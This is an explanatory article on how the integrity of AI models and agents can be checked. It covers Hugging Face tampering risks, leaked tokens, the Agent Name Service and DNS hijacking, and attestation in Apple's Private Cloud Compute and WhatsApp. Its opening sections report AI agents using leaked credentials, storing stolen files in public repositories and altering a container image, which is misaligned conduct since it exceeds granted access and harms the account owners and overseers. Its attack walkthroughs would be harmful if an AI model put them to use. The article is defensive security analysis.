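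Models on Hugging Face are harder to check than the company's own software. Hugging Face built its container images and knows what they should contain, but other people upload the models and often change them. If an agent had used one of the 14 credentials to upload new weights, the commit would have looked like an ordinary update by the account's owner, and only the owner could have recognised it as false. This is presumably why Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

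Hugging Face could check whether each stored file still matches the digest recorded when it was uploaded. This would catch an intruder who had changed the files directly in storage, but not one who had used a stolen token. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for the largest Llama model, one machine needs about ten days to read a petabyte, and Hugging Face stores many petabytes. The company could divide the work among many machines or start with the most popular models.

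Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, partly because investigators struggled to tell real malware from pieces of the test that the agents had left behind. Hugging Face can't rebuild a user's model this way if the hub held the only good copy of the weights.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone with a copy of a model from before 9 July could download the model again and compare the digests of the two copies. Thousands of people probably have such a copy of a popular model, but the publisher may be the only one with an old copy of an obscure model.

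Someone with an old copy of the whole repository could also use Git to check whether the saved commit is still an ancestor of the current one, which works much like a consistency proof in a transparency log. If it isn't, someone has rewritten the history. Publishers sometimes do this for innocent reasons, such as removing a file uploaded by mistake, so the next step would be to ask the publisher.

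A match in these checks shows only that Hugging Face sent the genuine files to one person on one occasion. An intruder could still have sent altered files to someone else. Outsiders also can't check private models, which only their owners and the hub can see.

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two public repositories that the agents used to store tools and stolen files. Without help from Hugging Face or OpenAI, HiddenLayer's monitoring software listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, along with their commit histories. The agents also changed a container image for a purpose HiddenLayer couldn't determine. If Hugging Face publishes that image, the company's digest comparison should have exposed the change. HiddenLayer acknowledges that other people have to trust its account of where the files came from.

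OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess the models' behaviour. Neither task requires comparing the model files on Hugging Face with digests from before the attack.

An independent group could make such a comparison possible next time by regularly saving the hub's current commit identifiers and putting a digest of the list in a public log. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* started from about 1.92 million models, whose identifiers would take up only 38 megabytes at 20 bytes each, not counting the models' names. The list would show what the hub was offering on a known date, and neither Hugging Face nor an intruder could revise it afterwards without being detected. It wouldn't show whether the files were good to begin with.

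Hugging Face already does something like this for its own statements. Its blog is in a public Git repository, so Dubach could link to the exact commits in which the company corrected its timeline. On 30 July, for example, it withdrew a claim that the stolen datasets held answer keys and wrote instead that their names and files suggested a connection with the test.

### One model with an outside digest and one without

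In a hypothetical example, two publishers, Ash and Birch, both release the toy model on Hugging Face in June. Ash also posts the weights' digest, 3e23e816, on a website with its own password, but Birch doesn't. On 12 July, an intruder with full control of the hub changes the weights in both models from b to c and updates the displayed digests to 2e7d2c03. There is no evidence that anything like this happened.

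A new user who downloads Ash's model on 17 July computes 2e7d2c03, finds 3e23e816 on Ash's website and knows that something is wrong. A new user of Birch's model also computes 2e7d2c03, which matches the value the hub displays, so everything appears to be fine. This user could discover the change only by finding someone with an older copy or asking Birch.

If Birch kept the original weights on its own computers, it can still compute their digest on 17 July and announce it, and users can then detect the altered copy. But if Birch deleted its copy to save space, it may have nothing to compare.

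Suppose instead that the intruder changed nothing, which is more likely. Ash's users can confirm this for their own downloads in a few minutes using Ash's digest, without having to trust the company that was broken into. Birch's users still have to rely on Hugging Face's statement that it found no evidence of tampering.

A digest in the model card, the description on the model's page, wouldn't do this, because the card is a file in the same repository as the weights.

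### Leaked tokens

An attacker with a leaked token doesn't need to break into Hugging Face. The 1,681 leaked tokens mentioned earlier date from 2023. A breach in 2024 exposed more secrets from Spaces, and Secure Blink reports that it pushed Hugging Face towards fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to certain repositories or actions. Nobody can upload weights with a leaked read-only token.

Powerful tokens still turn up in public. The 14 credentials in July 2026 came from a single public dataset. In May, during an unrelated training run, OpenAI's agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. These finds show that an AI system will come across working tokens while looking for something else, but not whether leaks have become more or less common since 2023, because the agents weren't conducting a survey. Delinea argues that this changes the risk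 from old leaks, since it is now practical for an attacker to find and test every secret an organisation has ever exposed.

A pinned commit protects existing users against a leaked token. A digest posted elsewhere protects new users too, provided the thief can't also edit the place where it is posted. But if the thief calls the altered weights "version 1.1" and the publisher's website lists only version 1.0, many people will assume the publisher forgot to update the website instead of suspecting tampering. A "verified" mark on the account doesn't help, because the account is genuine.

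Hubs could also rely less on long-lived tokens, as PyPI has done with trusted publishing, but attacks on that system show that thieves will then target the publisher's workflow.

### Impostors and reused names

The harmful part of the fake OpenAI privacy filter of May 2026 was a file named loader.py, which downloaded malware when a user ran it. The attackers did not need to break in or steal a token.

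Checking only the weights would miss an attack like this, because an impostor can copy the genuine weights unchanged. Comparing the repository's files with a full manifest from OpenAI, not the impostor's page, would reveal the extra file.

Checking the account name would have been simpler. OpenAI publishes its models under the name "openai", and a user who knew that had no reason to trust an account called Open-OSS. But people often don't know the right name, and a plausible one can fool even insiders. In an earlier case, a security researcher registered a company's name as an organisation on Hugging Face, without any verification. The company's employees took it for the official account, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change.

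Knowing a model's correct name doesn't help if the account name has a new owner. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported that an attacker could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a malicious model under the old model's name. Software that fetched the original by name would fetch the attacker's version instead. Unit 42 notified Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft, but warned that the problem remained for any organisation that pulls models by name alone. Bloom Security later found much the same weakness in npm.

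Pinning a commit protects well against reused names. The name's new owner can't produce different files with the old commit identifier, so software that checks the identifier will reject altered files. If the new owner uploads an exact copy of the old repository, the pin will work again, but the user will get the genuine model.

| Attack | Digests of all files, posted by the publisher elsewhere | Commit pinned before the attack | Verified publisher name |
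|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder controls the hub | Stops it | Stops it if the user's software recomputes the digests | No help, since the intruder may control the mark |
| Leaked publisher token | Stops it if the token can't change the posted digests | Stops it | No help, since the account is genuine |
| Impostor account | Stops it if the user finds the real publisher's list | No help to a first-time user | Stops it if the user looks |
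| Reused account name | Stops it | Stops it | Helps only if the hub removes the mark when an account closes and the user notices |

Each check takes some effort from the user, and software that loads models automatically won't check for a "verified" mark. Hugging Face could prevent name reuse for all users by never reassigning a deleted account's name. Developers could also make loading tools save the commit identifier the first time someone loads a model and prompt the user before accepting a different one.

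## The Agent Name Service and records in the DNS

A publisher that wants to post a digest away from its model hub may already be able to use the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The DNS lets the owner of a domain such as example.com publish short text records that any computer can look up. The Agent Name Service (ANS), which originated at GoDaddy, the largest seller of domain names, uses these records to identify AI agents, programs in which a language model acts for someone, for example by ordering supplies. At its highest level of checking, ANS combines a certificate, the DNS and a public log, but a thief who takes over a domain's DNS account may be able to get past all three.

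### Publishing and signing a record

The owner of example.com rents the name from a registrar, a company that sells domain names. The registrar tells the operator of .com which servers hold the domain's records. The owner edits the records through an account with a DNS provider, which is often the registrar itself. A TXT record holds free text. When a user's computer looks up the record, it usually sends the query to a resolver, a server that fetches the record and keeps a copy for a period the owner has set.

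Ordinary DNS answers are unsigned, so an attacker who controls the network can forge them. DNSSEC adds a chain of signatures. For a .com domain, the domain's operator signs its records with a key, the operator of .com signs a digest of that key, and the operators of the DNS root, the top of the directory, sign a digest of .com's key. Resolvers come with the root's public key, so they can follow the chain down to the record and reject a forgery.

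A valid signature shows that the record came from whoever controls the domain's key. Many DNS providers hold that key for their customers and automatically sign whatever the account holder enters, so DNSSEC doesn't stop someone with a stolen password from changing the record. It also may not protect the record between the resolver and the program that requested it. GoDaddy's *ans* (2026), the open-source version of ANS, passes on a flag that the resolver sets to indicate it has checked the signatures. A program that relies on this flag has to trust the resolver and the connection to it.

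DANE, short for DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities, uses DNSSEC to state which certificate a server should have. Browsers normally accept a certificate from any of a long list of authorities, which is why the break-in at DigiNotar was so damaging. With DANE, the domain's owner pins one certificate in a TLSA record:

`_443._tcp.support.example.com  TLSA  3 0 1  (digest of the certificate)`

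The first part gives the port for encrypted web traffic and the server's name. The 3 means the digest is of the server's own certificate rather than a certificate authority's, the 0 means it covers the whole certificate, and the 1 stands for SHA-256. The client hashes the certificate the server presents and compares the result with the record. If DNSSEC can't confirm the record, the client has to ignore it and use the ordinary certificate check instead.

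### How ANS registers an agent

According to It's FOSS, GoDaddy had ANS running months before the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, became involved. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an April 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), sets out the design. Courtney works at GoDaddy. The draft was an individual submission without the IETF's endorsement, and it was due to expire on 15 October. No later version seems to have appeared at the IETF.

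Work on ANS has moved to the Linux Foundation, which made it one of its projects on 10 November. The specification there consists of seven documents, which have in practice replaced the IETF draft but are still drafts themselves. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that all seven still had version numbers of 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. A proposal to mark them "Active" was still pending on 19 November.

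Suppose a company wants to register version 1.5.0 of its customer-support agent. Under the April draft, this takes five steps:

1. The company sends a registration authority the domain support.example.com, the version number, the agent's web address and a request for a certificate.
2. The registration authority asks the company to prove that it controls the domain, either by putting a given value in a TXT record or by posting it on the domain's web server.
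3. The registration authority obtains two certificates for the company. A public authority issues an ordinary one for support.example.com, unless the company already has one. A private authority issues an identity certificate for ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com, a name that includes the version. Industry rules stop public authorities from putting this kind of name in a certificate.
4. The registration authority records the version and the digests of both certificates in a public log.
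5. The registration authority sends the company its certificates, and the company publishes the DNS records. One gives the location of the agent's description, another (the "badge" record) gives the address of its log entry, and a TLSA record pins the web certificate.

Every change to the agent's software is supposed to come with a new version number, identity certificate and log entry. Le Fil IA adds that nobody can reuse a version number, so a company that wants to return to older code has to register it under a new, higher number. This should help against rollback, because a client that stores the last version number it received can refuse a lower one.

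The TLSA record may cause trouble when certificates expire. GoDaddy's earlier design pinned only the server's public key, which can stay the same when the certificate is renewed. Courtney and colleagues pin the whole certificate so that clients can use one digest for both the DNS check and the log check. Each new web certificate therefore needs a new TLSA record, but their list of operations shows no DNS change for a renewal. If a company followed the list literally, its genuine agent would fail the DANE check after a renewal.

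### Bronze, Silver and Gold

Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking:

| Level | What the client checks | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The web certificate comes from a recognised authority | Someone who controlled the domain obtained the certificate |
| Silver | The certificate also matches the TLSA record | Protection if an authority issues a false certificate |
| Gold | The certificate also matches an entry in the log | Evidence that someone registered it as part of this version |

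The levels describe what the client did, not the quality of the agent, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent. A client might accept Bronze for a weather report and insist on Gold before paying a supplier $50,000.

During registration, the authority checks whether the domain has DNSSEC. If it doesn't, the authority issues a warning, notes this in the log and continues. The newer documents don't require DNSSEC either. An agent without it can't reach Silver or, strictly speaking, Gold, which includes the Silver check. But DANE is optional in GoDaddy's verification software, so a client can go from the certificate to the log without checking DANE. The client may then be reading the log's address from a DNS answer that anyone on the network could have forged.

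If the domain had DNSSEC at registration, according to the log entry, but no longer has it, a cautious client could refuse to connect.

A client can also drop to a lower level automatically. If it can't reach the log, it falls back to Silver and records the downgrade, and if DNSSEC fails as well, it falls back to Bronze. This keeps agents working during an outage, but it also lets an attacker disable the log check by blocking the client's connection to the log. For a $50,000 payment, it would be better to wait than to accept a lower level.

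### A thief in the DNS account

Now suppose a thief steals the login for the company's DNS account. The company's servers, private keys and ANS account are all still safe.

The thief points support.example.com at a different server, then applies to a public authority for a web certificate for that name. The authority asks for a given value in a TXT record. The thief adds the value and receives a valid certificate, so the Bronze check passes. The thief then puts the new certificate's digest in the TLSA record, the DNS provider signs it automatically, and the Silver check passes too. The thief needs only one password to pass both the certificate and DNS checks, although Courtney and colleagues describe them as independent.

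A company can make this harder by keeping its DNSSEC key on its own machine and uploading records it has already signed. The thief then can't sign a new TLSA record. But a thief who also gets into the registrar account can still tell the operator of .com that the domain no longer uses DNSSEC, and clients will fall back to Bronze.

GoDaddy's *Building Trust at Internet Scale* (2025) presented proof of domain control as a way to ensure that "only legitimate domain owners can register agents". This check keeps out people without access to the domain, but a thief with the owner's password can also pass it.

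The log makes the attack harder. The genuine entry contains the digest of the company's certificate, which doesn't match the thief's, and the thief can't edit the entry. However, the client finds the entry through the badge record, which is in the DNS, and the thief can point that record at a fake log. The ANS design allows clients to download the log's public keys from the log itself. A client that downloads them from the address in the badge record will get the thief's keys and accept the fake log. GoDaddy's verification tool can use a saved key instead, which prevents this. The thief can also point the badge record at a server that never responds. A client that treats this as an outage will fall back to Silver, which the thief has already defeated.

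The thief could also register a new version, because registration requires little more than proof of domain control. The thief would call it 1.5.1 and get a real identity certificate and an entry in the real log. The company's own registration wouldn't prevent this, because the registration authority must revoke the earlier registration when a different operator registers a domain that already has an active agent. That rule makes sense when a domain has changed hands, but here ANS would revoke the victim's agent and keep the thief's.

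| What the thief has done | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected the domain and obtained a new certificate | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Also changed the TLSA record | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Also pointed the badge record at a dead server | Passes | Passes | Client may fall back to Silver |
| Also registered version 1.5.1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The table assumes that the domain uses DNSSEC, the provider signs its records and the client has saved the genuine log's key. A client that accepts only version 1.5.0 would reject the thief's version, but under the draft, clients choose the highest version offered.

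The registration leaves evidence in the log, which now shows a version that the company never made and the revocation of a version that it did make. If the company watches the log, it can react quickly. It can also look for the thief's web certificate in the Certificate Transparency logs. A thief who stops before registering a new version leaves no trace in the ANS log.

ANS's own monitors compare an agent's DNS records and description with the log, but they may not detect either form of the attack. The checks that Courtney and colleagues list don't cover the TLSA record or the web certificate. A thief could change those two, copy the agent's description to the new server and leave everything on the list unchanged. After the thief registers version 1.5.1 and updates the records, the DNS and the log match again.

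Once the company recovers its DNS account, it can register version 1.5.2, and the registration authority should then revoke the thief's version. Some clients check a saved receipt and a short-lived status token instead of contacting the log. Le Fil IA reports that these clients could keep accepting a revoked agent for up to 2 hours and 10 minutes.

The registration authority could block this attack by requiring the holder of the previous version's identity key to approve each new version, since the DNS thief doesn't have that key. People lose keys and sell domains, so the authority would also need a way to approve new versions without the old key, perhaps with a waiting period of a few days and a notice to the current operator.

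Checking the company's legal identity would also help. An agent's registration can include a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies an organisation whatever domains it uses. The identifier is optional in the April draft, and in November the part of the new specification that covers it was "Postponed". Without this check, ANS only partly solves the problem Courtney and colleagues start from, in which an attacker registers a domain resembling a supplier's and collects the $50,000. The attacker owns the look-alike domain, so an agent there could pass every check up to Gold.

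A thief who takes over a company's DNS account can do damage beyond ANS by redirecting the company's email, requesting a password reset from a model hub and uploading altered weights. If the company's Sigstore identity is an email address at the same domain, the thief may be able to sign the altered weights too.

### One company behind several checks

A break-in at GoDaddy, which operates ANS, could affect many customers at once. GoDaddy says it built ANS in a few months by reusing its own DNS services and a certificate service that manages more than 100 million active certificates. It also hosts the log, so if a customer also buys its domain there, everything a Gold client consults may depend on GoDaddy.

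One GoDaddy employee can't necessarily change everything. GoDaddy describes separate services that communicate through fixed interfaces, and it keeps the log's signing key in special hardware at Amazon. The hardware prevents an intruder from copying the key, but not from using it to sign something false.

Courtney and colleagues would also bar the registration authority from editing TLSA records, so that an intruder in its systems couldn't forge them. It isn't clear whether GoDaddy follows this rule. GoDaddy says the registry asks the company's DNS services to create an agent's records, including TLSA records, but outsiders can't see what permissions the registry has.

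Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if the same organisation runs both the registration authority and the log, an intruder could forge entries "with no independent check". They propose publishing the log's checkpoints on an outside ledger and letting different organisations run the two services.

### Anchoring the log in an outside ledger

The ledger is Hedera, a public record that a group of organisations runs jointly. *HCS-27 Standard*, by Snitker of GoDaddy, defines the format for the checkpoints. The log's operator posts the latest checkpoint at regular intervals, for example every five minutes, along with the size and root of the previous one. Hedera timestamps the messages and fixes their order.

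If the operator later deletes an entry, the log no longer matches the roots on the ledger. The operator can't backdate a new entry to last month, because last month's root doesn't cover it. If the operator shows one client a different copy of the log, the client can detect this by comparing that copy's root with the one on Hedera.

These protections depend on somebody making the comparison. Hedera stores the messages without checking that each log extends the previous one, whereas a witness would refuse to sign a log that didn't. Snitker warns that an operator could post two conflicting series of checkpoints, stop posting or withhold the proofs that auditors need. Auditors are supposed to settle on one series and watch it, but clients don't have to consult the ledger at all.

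The ledger also doesn't show whether an entry is true. If an intruder at GoDaddy adds a false registration and leaves it in the log, the next checkpoint will cover it like any other entry. Courtney and colleagues call outside checkpoints the main defence against forged entries by a single operator, but the checkpoints mostly prevent that operator from hiding or backdating a forgery, and the domain's real owner still has to spot it.

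Under federation, many organisations would run registration authorities and logs, so an intruder at a registration authority couldn't also delete the evidence from the log. But federation might make forgery easier, because if clients accept any approved registration authority, an attacker can pick the weakest. DANE was meant to solve this problem for web certificates.

Neither defence was clearly in use by December 2026:

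| Defence | Evidence of use |
|---|---|
| Public log | GoDaddy runs one |
| Checkpoints on Hedera | The format is a draft, and no source confirms that GoDaddy's live log uses it |
| Outside witnesses | Not among the finished features of the open-source version in June 2026 |
| Several registration authorities | Future work in the April draft, with no sign yet of a second public one |

The evidence on whether the log's checkpoints are published to the ledger is mixed. A summary of a talk, Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *ANS, Agents & Consensus*, says they are, but this may refer to the design. In June, GoDaddy's list of finished features for the open-source version didn't mention a ledger. According to the same list, real checks of domain control through the DNS were still to be added, and the default settings for trying out the software accept any DNS records. GoDaddy's live service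 is separate and may do more.

Eleven organisations support ANS, and CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* lists Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce among them. Their support could lead to federation, but it doesn't show that any of them runs a registration authority or a log.

Other proposals would not use a central registration authority. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes one from the Groundmark project. The agent signs its requests, its public key is stored in a TXT record protected by DNSSEC, and an identity service confirms who operates the agent. This removes much of the risk from a single operator, but an attacker who got into the DNS account could replace the key. The IETF held a special session on such proposals in July 2026 and had not formed a working group by September.

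### Declared versions and the weights in use

An ANS entry records which version the operator declared and when. It doesn't show which weights or system prompt the agent is using. Suppose the company's agent passes a safety audit as version 1.5.0, and a week later the company switches to a cheaper model without registering a new version. The domain, certificates and log entry are all unchanged, so a client still reaches Gold.

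Courtney and colleagues mention almost exactly this case as a reason for creating ANS. They require a new version for every change, which works if the operator is honest and careful. The monitors compare the agent's published description with the digest in the log, but the description covers details such as the agent's name, web addresses and functions. Courtney and colleagues list proof of what software an agent is running as future work.

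An honest company could still use ANS to commit to a particular model. The company could put the digest of the model's manifest in the agent's description. If it submits the description when it registers, the log will record a digest that covers the description. Anyone who later obtained the weights, such as an auditor, could check them against the company's dated statement.

### A model digest in a TXT record

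A publisher of open weights could skip ANS and put the digest directly in the DNS. Here is an illustration for the toy model, which isn't part of ANS or any other standard:

`toy-1-0._model.example.com  3600  TXT  "sha256=3e23e816..."`

The name includes the model's version, and 3600 is the number of seconds a resolver may keep a copy. The value is the start of the digest of the toy model's weights. A real publisher would give the full digest of the manifest, so that one short record covers every file. A user's software would download the model and its manifest, check the files against the manifest, look up the record, confirm its DNSSEC signature, and compare the digest in the record with the manifest's digest.

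This would have given Ash, the publisher in the earlier example, another way to protect new users from an intruder at Hugging Face, since the hub's staff and systems don't control example.com. But users have to know that example.com is the right domain, and they can't rely on a link on the model's page because the intruder could change it.

The DNS gives out the current record and keeps no public list of earlier ones. A thief could change the digest for an hour, wait for one target to download the altered model, and then restore the genuine digest. Someone who had saved the false record with its DNSSEC signatures could later show that the domain's key had signed it, but hardly anyone saves DNS answers. The publisher can also enter each digest in a transparency log, and users' software can refuse any digest that isn't in the log.

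A DNS provider can also give different answers to different people. Websites use this to send visitors to a nearby server, but an intruder at the provider could use it to give one ministry a false digest with a valid signature.

Caching can cause false alarms. If a record can be cached for an hour and the publisher corrects it at noon, a resolver that fetched it at 11:59 may return the old digest until 12:59. A separate record for each version avoids most of this, as long as the publisher creates the record before releasing the model and never changes it. System prompts are harder because they can change several times a day. Caching also prolongs an attack, since resolvers may keep returning a false digest after the publisher has removed it.

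Domains expire if their owners stop paying for them. A small research group might lose its domain a few years after its last release, and whoever registers the name next can publish new digests under it. Old software that still relies on the domain will accept them. Under the ANS draft, the registration authority revokes an agent if its domain repeatedly fails the control check, but TXT records have no such safeguard.

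A publisher that pays for its domain on time still depends on its registrar. The registrar can point the domain at different DNS servers and replace the key that DNSSEC relies on. Anyone who breaks into the publisher's account there, or persuades the support staff to reset its password, can do the same. The operator of .com has similar powers over every .com name. Users who saved the digest earlier can still detect a false one, but a first-time user would see a correctly signed record.

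## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and proof of what a server runs

Signatures, logs and DNS records help people who have a model's files, but someone who uses a model over the internet never receives the files and can't use a published digest to check whether the server is running the genuine weights or a cheaper substitute. The main way to check this is remote attestation. The server's hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and the user's device compares this with a public list before sending any data. Apple uses remote attestation for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed PCC to protect privacy, but the same check can reveal that someone has altered the software.

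### How an Apple device checks a server

As a server starts, its hardware computes a digest, called a measurement, of each piece of software. A chip in the server signs the measurements with a private key that nobody can read out, and the chip's maker provides a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a design for testing secret models, points out that neither the cloud company nor the software's owner can forge the signed measurements, because the signature can be traced back to the chip maker.

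Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the original announcement, describes a process with five main steps:

1. Apple adds the measurements of each software release to a public log and publishes the software for researchers to examine.
2. Apple inspects each server at the factory and again at the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process. It then issues a certificate for keys in the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor.
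3. The server starts up, loads only code that Apple has signed, and measures it.
4. The server gives the user's device its certificate, its signed measurements and a public key for encrypting requests.
5. The device checks the certificate and looks for the measurements in the log. If they match a release, it encrypts the request to that server's key. If they don't, it sends nothing.

A rogue server could pass a genuine server's attestation to the user's device, but it couldn't decrypt the request that came back, because the private key stays in the genuine server's Secure Enclave.

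If an intruder at the data centre installs altered software, users' devices refuse to connect because the software's measurements aren't in the log. To get past this check, the intruder would have to get Apple's signature on the altered version and add it to the log, where researchers could find it. Devices run this check automatically, whereas most checks on downloaded models depend on someone choosing to run them.

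Apple also makes it hard to direct a particular person's requests to an altered server. An outside company relays each request and hides the user's IP address, and the system that selects servers doesn't know who is asking, so an attacker who controls a few servers can't choose whose requests reach them.

### Weights, prompts and the log's operator

Apple promises to log the measurements of all code that runs on PCC, but it is less specific about model weights. It gives "all code and model assets" the same protection against alteration, which should stop an intruder from editing the weights on a server. However, Apple doesn't state in the announcement that it logs each model's digest, so it is unclear whether outsiders could tell from the log that Apple had switched models. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, Apple's security guide has a chapter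 on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that control a running server's behaviour. The weights may or may not be among those assets.

A cruder way to check whether the model has changed is to repeat earlier requests and compare the answers. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, ran standard AI tests on PCC from December 2025 to early March 2026. Because Apple and Google had announced a new model in January, the researchers repeated some of their earlier requests and found that the answers had not changed.

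Apple's announcement doesn't mention system prompts either. At least some of the prompt seems to come from the user's device, which assembles the request, and Dittmar and colleagues changed the system prompt in their own requests. Researchers can look for that text on their own devices. If Apple adds further instructions on the server, the log would cover them only if they are part of the measured software. An instruction that arrived later as a setting could go unnoticed, much as xAI's retired instructions reached Grok through code outside the published prompts.

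Apple appears to run the log itself, and it names no outside witness in its announcements. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, introduced tools that let anyone check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac. A researcher who had saved an earlier checkpoint could use these tools to detect a deleted entry. The tools are less useful against a split view, where some devices see a different log from the one researchers see. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that detecting a split view takes outside readers or witnesses.

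### Objections to Apple's design

In its own data centres, Apple makes the chips, certifies them, writes the software and apparently runs the log. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review of the first announcement, praised the design but warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys".

A commenter quoted in the blog post *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024) says Apple could abuse this position by generating a key outside the factory and certifying it as the key of a genuine PCC server. Whoever held that key could sign any measurements, and a user's device couldn't tell. The commenter argues that ordinary confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a server's operator out of the programs it runs, avoids the problem because one company makes the chips and another runs the servers.

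Apple has several teams cross-check the hardware in front of the outside observer, so one stolen password probably isn't enough to certify a false server. But the commenter points out that Apple controls the process the observer takes part in, which means the cross-check offers much less protection against an order from the top of the company.

Apple's publishing schedule is another weakness. Devices can use a release once it is in the log, but Apple may take up to 90 days to publish the software itself. A harmful release could run for much of that time before outsiders can examine it, although the log entry would remain as evidence.

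Researchers also can't reproduce Apple's builds. A build is reproducible if anyone can compile the source code and get the same program, bit for bit. Apple publishes only part of the source code for PCC, so researchers have to study the finished programs. Apple also removes the labels that would make those programs easier to read.

Dittmar and colleagues found a case where reading only the source code would mislead someone about what the server checks. The code includes a step that verifies the signature on the token a device presents to show that it may use PCC, but when they replaced the signature with zeros, the server still accepted the token. They also found that supposedly single-use tokens worked between two and five times. Neither flaw would let an attacker change the model. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the checks.

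Even if the builds were reproducible, somebody would still have to work out what the software does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of PCC with two versions of a photo-processing program, one that deleted everything afterwards and one that secretly kept some data. They put both versions in the log, and the client accepted both. The two versions returned identical files for all 27 test photographs.

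The secret data took up about 48 kilobytes per photograph, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel copy almost perfectly. The program fed this copy, x, into a simple neural network as if to train it. One unit of the network computes w·x + b, and training involves calculating how the network's error changes as w and b are adjusted. If the error changes at a rate d as b changes, it changes at the rate d·x as w changes. Dividing the second rate by the first gives x, so anyone with both rates can recover the picture. The version of the program that calculated these rates was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower in the main test.

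Husain and Nguyen stress that they have no evidence of Apple doing anything like this. Their result is close to inevitable, because they approved both versions themselves, and the client rejected the version with the extra code once they removed it from the log. On the real PCC, a researcher might find such code in the published software. The experiment is still a fair warning about relying on attestation alone, because a release with a backdoor or a hidden instruction would have an equally valid attestation if Apple approved it.

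### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple announced that some PCC requests would run in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists processors from Intel, graphics chips (GPUs) from NVIDIA and Google's Titan security chip. This partly answers the objection that Apple vouches for its own hardware, because Apple can't certify a fake Intel chip as genuine. But Google both makes Titan and runs the data centres, so relying on Titan alone would mean trusting Google to vouch for its own hardware.

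Apple says it also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that PCC uses, which should prevent an attacker from substituting a chip they have broken into elsewhere. For components that "could be abused to exfiltrate user data if compromised", Apple says attestation starts from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware and key on which all later checks depend.

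Apple doesn't list these components in the announcement or name the two vendors behind each one. InfoQ (2026) takes the rule to mean that an attacker who compromises only Intel, only NVIDIA or only Google can't break the chain of checks. This is a reasonable reading for the components that the rule covers, provided Apple's devices insist on both roots. Suppose, for example, that Intel's processor and Google's Titan chip both have to vouch for the program that reads users' requests:

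| What the attacker has | What happens |
|---|---|
| The power to forge Intel's report or Google's, but not both | The device refuses to connect |
| The power to forge both reports | Altered software passes, if the attacker can also satisfy the hardware ledger |
| Apple's approval for an altered release | The device connects, and the release is in the log |
| A way to exploit a flaw in the approved software | The device connects, because the measurements haven't changed |

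The third row matters most for tampering because Apple alone controls which software its devices trust. An attacker inside Apple's release process therefore doesn't need to forge anything at Intel or Google.

Apple also wrote the rule to prevent leaks of user data, so a component that could change the model's answers without leaking anything might have only one root of trust. Such a component would still be subject to some attestation, because Apple says outsiders should be able to verify every component, from firmware to applications.

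Husain and Nguyen note that adding vendors means users have to trust more firmware, more attestation systems and more supply chains. Requiring two reports makes it harder to lie about the software, but a flaw in any one chip could still expose the data it handles.

When Apple announced the extension, it said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* criticised this phased rollout and said outsiders still couldn't reproduce the builds. Apple has promised to publish all the finished programs, as it does for its own data centres. Researchers can then examine what the servers run, but can't confirm that it came from the published source code.

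### WhatsApp, Tinfoil and Azure

Meta uses a similar design, called Private Processing, for WhatsApp features such as summarising unread messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains its log more clearly than Apple explains its own. The log covers model weights as well as programs, and an outside company, currently Cloudflare, holds it. An intruder who took over Meta's release system might be able to log an altered model, but couldn't remove the entry without also getting past Cloudflare. The log probably covers prompts too, since NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed the system, examined "transparency proofs" for prompts as well as for server software.

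A second review, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One of these was that attestations had no guarantee of freshness, which could let an attacker reuse an old one.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes another flaw, in which the server loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurements. An attacker who could edit those files could inject code, and the measurements would still match the log. Heise's *Writing Help* reports that users' devices would accept an attestation from any AMD processor of the right type, including one that an attacker had broken into elsewhere. Apple's hardware ledger seems designed to prevent this. Heise also reports that the system at first made no security checks on its NVIDIA GPUs.

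CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta addressed every issue before releasing the feature, but Heise reports that it fixed most of the critical ones. The GPU problem seems to be fixed, since Meta's white paper describes a check that compares the GPU's signed report with values from NVIDIA and shuts the server down if they don't match. The servers also have a trusted clock that lets them reject expired software, which helps prevent rollback. Meta acknowledges that when a model needs several GPUs, data can travel between them unencrypted. To protect that data, it relies partly on the speed of the connection and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it.

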